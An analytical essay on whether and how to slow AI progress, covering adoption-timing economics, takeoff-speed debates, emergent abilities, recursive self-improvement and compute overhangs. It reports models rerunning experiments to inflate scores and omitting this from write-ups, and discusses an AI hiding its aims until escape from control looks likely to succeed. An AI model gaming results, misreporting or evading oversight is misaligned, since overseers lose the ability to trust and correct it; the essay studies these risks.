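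Suppose building on a piece of land earns 10 now and later either earns another 60 or does 40 in damage, with equal odds. The later outcomes average a gain of 10, so building now is worth 20. Waiting is worth only 10 if the owner learns nothing in the meantime. But if the owner will know the outcome by then, waiting is worth 30, because the owner builds only in the good case and earns 60 half the time. The extra 20 is the quasi-option value. It makes waiting the better choice here, but not always. If building earned 30 immediately, it would be worth 40 in total, and the owner should build now.

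The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and there must be an opportunity to learn. So a slowdown during which nobody learns anything has no quasi-option value, however dangerous the technology is.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that use it can't switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

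In the model, people grow more confident as time passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that a disaster would ever come, and an average wait of 20 years if it did. Twenty years without a disaster then lower the chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected cost of being stuck with it. The sectors where the technology could do the least damage should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster.

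Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example assumes that half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and that the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology deserves a slower introduction in sectors where the damage would exceed the benefits. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that a short delay sacrifices little of the total benefit when output grows quickly compared with the rate at which people discount the future. Where the damage would be small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly in the model because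 they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggested taxes on use, or temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors.

The model applies more to using AI than to developing it. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whatever society decides, and it does no damage unless it is used. Those assumptions fit harms such as disinformation, but not an AI system that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone has adopted it, which is one of the main dangers that pacing is supposed to reduce.

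### Learning in the laboratory or through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, came close to the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about harm arrives with time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans called this "lab learning". He assumed instead that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Under that assumption, people learn nothing by waiting, so delay loses its main precautionary benefit.

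The table below uses invented numbers in Gans's model to show the expected total value of each choice. Full use of an AI system brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 300 in each period, so one period of full use loses 5 on average. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full use in the first period always reveals any harm, while half use has a 50% chance of revealing it. In the laboratory columns, tests reveal any harm by the second period whether or not anyone uses the system.

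| Use in first period | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Half | 24.5 | 8.8 | 56.0 | 24.5 |
| Full | 53.5 | −9.5 | 53.5 | −9.5 |

If people learn only through use and can withdraw the system, they should use it fully from the start, even though they expect a small loss at first. If they can't withdraw it, half use is the best of the three choices. If laboratory tests can find the harm, they should wait. If the odds were slightly better, so that people expected a gain from using the system, laboratory tests would give them a reason to wait only if they couldn't withdraw it.

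Environmental economists had argued over the same assumption in the 1980s. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the original result for cases in which information comes from research, but agreed that it fails when information comes only from development. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal plants in a wild area without anyone developing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought that research was more often the relevant case. They added that when development is the only way to learn, a small amount may be enough, such as a few exploratory wells.

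Some of AI's harms are hard to assess before release. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how it will change a school system over ten years. Gans pointed out that generative AI offers students personal tuition but also makes their work harder to assess, which may demotivate them. Laboratory tests can find direct effects like these, but not how teachers, students and employers will respond to one another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before release.

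Acemoglu and Lensman accepted that early adoption might help people learn and suggested that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile. The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts: which harms can be found in tests, how much use it takes to find the rest, and whether people can still withdraw a system by then.

Gans's argument is strong against keeping finished models from users, but much weaker against limiting capability growth. Under such a limit, people could use existing models as widely as they liked and would have longer to discover each model's harms before a stronger one replaced it. Larsen and Dean's plan to shift computing power from research to customers would combine slower growth with wider use. A speed limit that delayed releases but let companies keep improving their models in private would restrict use without slowing growth.

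### Start early and take small steps

If people learn most from powerful systems, it might be wise to reach those systems sooner and then slow down. A 2023 forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, set out this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Its two writers had no connection with OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument, but wanted to state the reasoning behind the company's strategy as strongly as they could. They quoted Altman, who had written that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow.

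The argument is for a takeoff made up of many small steps, because safety research and regulation can keep up with small steps but may suddenly fall behind after a large one. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, for instance by having GPT-5 help align GPT-6. This works only if the helper is nearly as capable as the system it helps align, so a large jump in capability between generations would prevent it.

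The post also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to dangers they have seen, and the public can get used to AI while it is still fairly limited. If so, it makes sense to give up some time now for a longer takeoff. The post agrees that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but considers a slow takeoff more likely if it comes early, because at the time only a few companies, all Western, would have had to coordinate, and there was probably less unused computing power to feed a sudden jump.

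Whether a pause helps alignment research depends on how valuable time is during takeoff compared with time beforehand. One reader guessed that a pause which gains six months now would lose three months later. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. If both are right, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty. Under the first guess, the gain and loss are equal only if a month during takeoff is worth two months before it. A third reader objected to the whole strategy because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can choose to hurry but can't choose a slow takeoff. The writers agreed that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff.

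In 2023 this was an argument against slowing down, but it becomes an argument for slowing down once takeoff has begun, because time is most valuable then. AI now does enough AI research that this period may already have started. In a passage that the post quotes, Altman and his fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

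### Time for the rest of society

Many supporters of a slowdown worry at least as much about people outside the laboratories. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the pacing letter, warned that enormous, very rapid technological progress would strain already fragile social institutions. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would let people prepare for superintelligence and work through the difficulties it brings.

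Some of this preparation is technical. Google DeepMind wants defenders to use AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers get AI that can exploit them. But power companies and hospitals have to install the patches, and they work more slowly than AI laboratories. Legislatures are slower still. If it takes three years to pass a law and begin enforcing it, capability that doubles every four months will grow 512-fold in that time, and capability that doubles every year will grow eightfold. Keeping growth below 1.5-fold over those three years would require a doubling time of about five years.

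These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because society does not have to adapt to each model separately. A firm that starts using AI in 2026 can skip the models of 2023, and a well-written law can cover systems that don't exist yet. Governments also tend to regulate in response to events, so they may waste any time they gain before the danger is obvious. Even so, a laboratory that takes six months to correct a problem is much faster than a legislature that takes three years. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research would give an AI company time for several rounds of correction, but most legislatures would not have finished their first law.

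## What if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly?

The case for slower growth assumes that problems show up while there is still time to fix them. Many critics reply that dangerous AI will arrive suddenly, but this objection can mean four different things:

1. Capability jumps. A new model is far ahead of the last one, with nothing in between.
2. Capability grows smoothly, but too fast for people to keep up.
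3. Capability grows smoothly, but its consequences jump once it crosses some threshold.
4. Capability grows smoothly, but an AI behaves differently once it could succeed in deceiving or resisting people.

A speed limit would help most against very fast growth and least against an AI that waits for its chance.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute is between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. He argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world, and people would see what was coming. As a test, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently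 doubles about every 25 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their 2021 debate.

Yudkowsky replied that every process is continuous on some measure, but that people may not be watching that measure, or may not understand it until afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though each takes one year at the same rate of progress. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a reactor that almost could. Nobody could have learned much from that precursor in an hour.

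Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for millions of years. He argued that AI companies want their products to be useful and would make such improvements as soon as they could. Yudkowsky accepted that this made a difference, but thought the example still proved that a small change in design can produce a wide range of abilities at once.

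Yudkowsky also argues that nobody can rehearse the first critical attempt, meaning the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Experiments on weaker systems are safe because those systems could not kill everyone, but for the same reason they cannot prove that a safety method will work on a system that could. Christiano answers that people will be able to practise on systems that are only slightly weaker. This supports limiting step size, since smaller steps make the practice more realistic, though people would still face a first critical attempt.

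Events since 2021 fit Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's in at least one respect. Christiano predicted that AI coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually and greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened, and this is roughly what they have done. His economic test remains undecided. Yudkowsky never expected economic statistics to give a warning, because regulators might keep useful AI products off the market for longer than the takeoff lasts. He also expected the sharpest break to come near the end, so a gradual start is only weak evidence against his view.

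### How often has technology jumped?

Christiano and Yudkowsky each had several historical examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated in 2020, was an attempt to collect such cases systematically. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives, and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

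Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump worth more than a century of progress and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused these jumps, and the atomic bomb caused the largest in modern times. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, which AI Impacts counted as some 7,000 years of progress. Grace (2020) remarked in *Discontinuous progress in history* that progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

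The true frequency of large jumps is probably well below 32%, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. The rate would be 8% under its assumption that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

These figures offer limited reassurance because measuring jumps in decades is too coarse for AI. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 140 points, about five times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Even if the whole gain had come overnight, it would have been a jump of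 only ten months of progress. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning. A two-year jump would not count as a discontinuity in the AI Impacts study, but it would be four times as long as a six-month correction time.

The study also found that 15 of the trends changed sharply in their rate of growth at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden jump is a warning of faster growth. A speed limit might fail to prevent the jump but still restrain the growth that follows.

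### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

The overall performance of language models improves smoothly as developers scale them up, but some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of arithmetic such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10^23 operations.

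Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that apparent leaps in capability come from the choice of metric. They tested this on the GPT-3 family, reanalysed results from a large collection of benchmarks, and produced apparent emergence in image-processing models by choosing suitable metrics. A task with 20 steps, all of which a model must get right, shows how this can happen. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 1% of the time. Its success rate on the task rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. The model improves steadily at each step, but its score for the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply.

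Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise. A computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine made the same objection to the mirage paper. The all-or-nothing metric may also be the one that matters for safety, because a cyberattack with 19 of its 20 steps right can still fail completely.

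Later experiments found jumps that remain under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct exam answer. This score began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that whether a model learns a skill depends partly on luck. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting points. At many sizes, some models had learned the general method and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, though no model below a minimum size succeeded.

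The same thing happened with an actual language model. Zhao and colleagues erased part of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data were questions, nearly all 80 copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored at least 25%. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers. The successful copies had mostly learned to answer in the right format, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. But it suggests why a developer who trains one large model at each size can be surprised even though the odds of success were rising gradually. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concluded that smoother metrics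 remove some jumps and leave others.

Small steps can't prevent such a jump, but they limit how far a developer overshoots. Suppose an ability appears at 2 × 10^22 operations, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, and a developer has just trained a model with 10^22. If the next model uses ten times as much computation, it will land at five times the threshold. If each model uses 1.6 times as much as the last, the second new model will cross the threshold by only 28%. The developer can then study the ability while it is still weak, provided someone tests for it before the next training run.

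Limiting the growth of computation doesn't protect against a jump that comes from a better method, because nobody can control in advance when such methods are discovered. Regulators could still impose a waiting period after the jump, which would help as long as the new system remained under control.

### Smooth progress across a threshold

In 1903, aeroplanes had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour but could fly only a few hundred feet, so ships remained the fastest way across the Atlantic. Although the speed and range of aeroplanes improved step by step over the next 16 years, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when an aeroplane first flew the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

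The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace thought someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. People can anticipate a threshold if they know where it is and measure the right thing.

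Amodei's fear of AI agents that take over the internet involves a threshold of this kind. Suppose agents have hijacked 1,000 computers, and defenders eventually clean each one. If each hijacked computer leads to 0.9 new hijackings before it is cleaned, the fiftieth round will add about 5 hijacked computers. If each leads to 1.1, that round will add about 117,000. A small difference in the agents' skill can therefore determine whether the outbreak dies out or keeps spreading.

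Slower growth would give people more time to notice that small outbreaks were lasting longer and to patch their software, though the change at the threshold would be just as sudden. Patching pushes the threshold further away because each hijacked computer then leads to fewer new ones. If defenders improve as fast as the agents do, the agents never cross it. But this works only for thresholds that defenders can move and have thought to look for. They can patch vulnerable software, but a new way to make a biological virus more deadly may leave them nothing to patch.

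### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth is most likely to become too fast through recursive self-improvement. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2023 talk at Anthropic how this could cause runaway growth even with a fixed supply of chips.

His example begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After three papers, it has found enough improvements to run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two copies. The easiest improvements are now gone, so doubling efficiency again takes more papers. If it takes six, the two copies need three months, the same as the first doubling, and progress continues at a steady pace. If it takes only four, they finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down.

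The table continues the example and shows the month in which the AI completes each doubling if the number of papers keeps growing by the same factor.

| Doubling of efficiency | Each needs 1.33 times as many papers as the last | Each needs twice as many | Each needs 2.67 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Third | 6.3 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Fourth | 7.2 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
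| Fifth | 7.8 | 15.0 | 28.9 |

The general condition depends on a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AIs are available to do it, so the time per doubling changes by this factor:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, the factor is below 1 and growth accelerates without any new chips. If r is 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, growth slows. In the table, r is about 2.4, 1 and 0.7. With r at 2.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first nine months, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow growth.

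There is little evidence on the value of r. Davidson cited work by Epoch AI on image-recognition algorithms, in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts r just above 1, but the data were noisy and came from a single benchmark. He concluded only that diminishing returns might not prevent runaway growth. Even if r is below 1, the arrival of a huge AI workforce could cause a temporary burst of very fast progress.

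Davidson thought there was a real possibility that software progress would become ten times faster once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. At the time, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to train a given model by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At ten times that rate, training would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year. Davidson compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 within a year, but starting from a system already as good as the best human researchers.

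In his more detailed model from earlier in 2023, which Astral Codex Ten reviewed, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Superintelligence follows 1 to 12 months later. The model also had investors starting to take AI seriously around 2034, which the reviewer already thought was far too late, so its assumptions about speed may have been too cautious.

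#### What could slow the loop down?

Davidson considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection. A company with millions of AI researchers might still have to wait weeks for the results of each training run. He thought the AIs could partly get around this by catching bugs beforehand, stopping uninformative experiments early and learning more from each result. Economists he had spoken to were more sceptical. In an extreme version of their view, no amount of extra thinking could speed up progress more than two or three times.

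The disagreement is about how well thinking can substitute for computing power. Davidson's model represents this with a parameter in a standard economic formula, set at −0.5. In the simplest version, where the two inputs are equally important, unlimited thinking would raise output at most fourfold if computing power stayed fixed. In the full model, investment and the supply of chips can also grow, and an explosion still occurs under most settings.

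Companies might also lose months retraining each model from scratch to include the latest discoveries. Davidson replied that they could shorten the training. If research has made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company can train for one month instead of three and still gain a factor of about 3,300. Other improvements, such as better tools and prompts, require no retraining.

Work that AI can't do also limits how much it can speed up research. Research can become ten times faster only if the work AI can't accelerate took up no more than a tenth of the original time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that such tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' days. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments per person, but they had also received more computing power, so it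 is unclear how much AI agents contributed.

#### Can AI invent a new training method yet?

Epoch AI directly tested one of the hardest parts of the loop, in work described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. Neither could use the internet. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

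GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, though their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out.

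Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that agents lacked creativity and judgement.

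This is good evidence that the models could not yet run AI research unaided, but it comes from a single task. AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests it already does. Owen and Bye described progress as exceptionally fast and expected to repeat the test.

#### Limiting the loop

A speed limit targets this kind of suddenness directly, because capabilities grow without jumps and the only problem is how fast they grow. But the limit has to slow software progress, because everything in the table happens on a fixed number of chips.

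It also has to work early. In the fastest column, an inspector who visits every three months would find that efficiency had doubled by month 3 and was four to eight times its original level by month 6. By month 9, growth would have hit a physical limit and stopped. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, could not rule out that if automated research greatly accelerated AI, jumps as large as the one in hacking skill that came with Claude Mythos could happen every week or even every day. No legislature could respond to that after it had begun, so regulators would already need to have frequent measurements and the power to act on them.

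### An AI that waits for its chance

An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. Suppose an AI wants to escape human control, and that success is worth 1 to it and getting caught is worth -9. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%, so a rise from 89% to 91% would take the AI from behaving perfectly to trying to escape. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2021 debate, arguing that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious because it does not want to be caught.

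Astral Codex Ten gave an example in which an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to lie low for a year. If a speed limit made each doubling take 18 months, the AI would lie low for three years. People would have two more years to find out what it wanted, but its behavior would give them no more reason to investigate.

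The extra time could even make people overconfident. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption, each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. That inference is sound for an ordinary technology, but not for an AI that may be waiting for a chance to cause harm, because people should then expect a long quiet period whether the AI is safe or not.

There is more reason for hope if AI systems vary. Some may be reckless enough to try something at a 50% chance of success, and others may overestimate their chances. Smaller steps between models will produce more systems that are capable enough to try but too weak to succeed, so people are more likely to catch one in the attempt. They would then have to interpret what they saw correctly. Yudkowsky worried that developers would see an AI avoid actions they disapproved of and congratulate themselves on its good behaviour,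 when it had only learned what they could detect.

Researchers can also look for hidden intentions before a model acts on them. They can stage situations in which escape seems easy, or study the model's internal workings for signs of deception. A speed limit would give them more time to develop these methods, but it would let the next model go ahead on schedule even if the methods didn't work. A safety gate would suit this danger better, although it would need a test that a deceptive AI couldn't pass just by behaving well.

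## Does holding AI back store up a later jump?

A speed limit could also cause a jump. While it lasts, factories keep making chips, researchers keep finding better methods, and investors keep money ready for larger projects, but the limit lets developers turn only part of this into capability. The rest becomes an overhang, unused potential that developers could apply quickly once the limit ends. Capability would then jump towards the level it would have reached without a limit, causing the sudden change the limit was meant to prevent.

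A later jump would not take capability past where it would have been if AI had not been held back, so the harm would come from the speed of catching up. Fear of such a jump was part of Altman's case for building AGI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him as expecting an early start to mean "less of a compute overhang".

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that holding AI back leads to a later jump only if two conditions are met. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been, instead of resuming at its old rate from a lower level.

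### Chips, methods and products

People who talk about an overhang usually mean an overhang of chips. Developers could use the spare computing power to train a much larger model or to run more copies of an existing one. One reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about eight to run, so the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies.

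Chips that stay in use could also contribute to a later jump. If a company had moved chips from research to serving customers under a rule like Larsen and Dean's, it could move them back once the rule ended. In their illustration, that would give it 3.4 times as much computing power for research on new capabilities, though it would disappoint its customers.

An overhang of methods builds up when researchers keep making discoveries that developers aren't allowed to apply. This kind of overhang may be the fastest to turn into a jump in capability, since using a known algorithm doesn't require building a new factory.

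The third kind is a gap between what models can do and what people use. A rule that delays releases but not training would widen it. The public would then meet several years of progress at once, perhaps from a competitor that had built something similar in the meantime. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, listed this among the ways restraint can backfire, because built-up progress could harm a civilisation that has had no chance to adapt to it.

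Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, used "overhang" differently in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026). He meant the problems AI companies face because their models improve so fast. In this sense, rapid progress creates overhangs and a slowdown reduces them, which is the reverse of the usual argument. He thought the companies' calls for pacing were sincere but would also serve their business interests.

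### How large would the gap be?

Suppose that the computing power available for training grows 3 times a year, and a rate limit allows developers to increase their use by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. The gap between what they have and what they may use is then:

gap = (yearly growth of supply / yearly growth of permitted use)^years

| Years | Available | Permitted by rate limit | Gap under rate limit | Gap under full pause |
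|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 27 |

If the restriction ended after three years, developers under the rate limit could immediately increase their use about sevenfold, and developers under a pause could increase it 27-fold. Those jumps equal about 21 months and three years of unrestrained growth, respectively. A rate limit therefore still allows a later jump, but a smaller one than a pause of the same length.

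The assumed growth in supply may be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and the computation used to train frontier models by a factor of about 2.4. If supply grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, the gaps after three years are about 3 and 12.

Restraint would probably also slow the growth in supply, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to build better models. If supply only doubled each year, the gaps would be factors of 2 and 8.

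Ending the limit gradually replaces the jump with a period of faster growth, during which permitted use of computing power grows faster than supply until the gap closes. If permitted use grew fivefold a year while supply grew threefold, developers would need almost four years to close the gap left by the rate limit and about six and a half years to close the one left by the pause. A government that found even this too fast could keep the limit and leave some computing power permanently unused.

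A rule that controls capability more tightly also stores up a larger jump. Under a limit on training computation, developers can apply each new method as they find it, so only chips accumulate. A limit on capability itself makes them hold back methods too, and at the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Davidson cited, three years of better methods are worth 16 times as many chips. If the limit allowed progress worth 0.2 orders of magnitude of computation a year from both sources together, the gap after three years would be about 107 times. A pause on all new models would leave a gap of about 430 times.

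### Belrose and Stein-Perlman

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) gave the overhang as one of several reasons to oppose a pause. Most proposals at the time would have stopped developers from training stronger models but let research continue on chips, which are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computers. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, better chips would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Users would get some of this gain during the pause, because cheaper computing lets an existing model draft several answers, compare them and check its work. Developers could use the rest for training as soon as the pause ended.

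Belrose agreed that a gradual end would help, but noted that legal computing power would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule. She expected the end of a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

Her figures are a weaker objection to a rate limit than to a pause. Sixteenfold growth in ten years is about 1.3 times a year. Nardo's limit would allow 1.6 times, so developers could use every improvement in chips as it came. An overhang would arise only if companies also bought more chips each year than the limit let them use, and they would have much less reason to do that if they expected the limit to last.

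Stein-Perlman replied to Belrose that a rapid rise in training computation was less likely than she thought, and would be smaller and less harmful. The price of chips did not seem to determine the size of the largest training runs. Companies could have afforded a billion-dollar run by 2023, yet none had made one. He guessed that returns diminished sharply beyond a certain size, or that very large clusters of chips were hard to operate. Belrose herself had cited diminishing returns to computation as a reason to expect a slow takeoff without a pause, but they would also make a rebound less dramatic.

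Developers also learn by doing. Stein-Perlman thought a company would do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had done one of 10^27 operations a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff and data, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of this, so a company would resume without some of the experience and resources it would otherwise have gained.

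The two also disagreed about how bad a rebound would be. Stein-Perlman was willing to accept a small overhang for a moderate delay, partly because he thought research on existing models would still be useful for more powerful ones. But he thought rapid progress was especially risky near the most dangerous levels of capability, where time is most valuable. A limit that collapsed there could do more harm than one that collapsed years earlier.

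AI may since have had a small rebound too, if gw was right that delayed progress explains most of the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. In that case, Stein-Perlman's second condition can hold, at least for pretraining. But OpenAI had kept improving its models by other means during the delay, and a company under a general limit would have fewer ways to stay in practice.

A rebound would be slower if companies came out of a limit with unspent money rather than chips already in data centres, because they would first have to build the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors unsure of their returns prefer to expand in steps.

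### Overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for rebounds in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. He was looking for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then faster growth because an important input had improved in the meantime.

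The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not rise much again until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very rapid gains followed, though the record did not quite return to its earlier trend before stalling again. Record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so the pause in record-breaking did not slow engine development. AI, however, is one of the main markets for its most important input, so holding AI back could also slow the development of that input and leave less progress stored up for a later jump.

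Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three technical improvements at once, and then it fully recovered. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as one design replaced another. We can't infer much from either pattern about what happens when a law stops progress and is then repealed.

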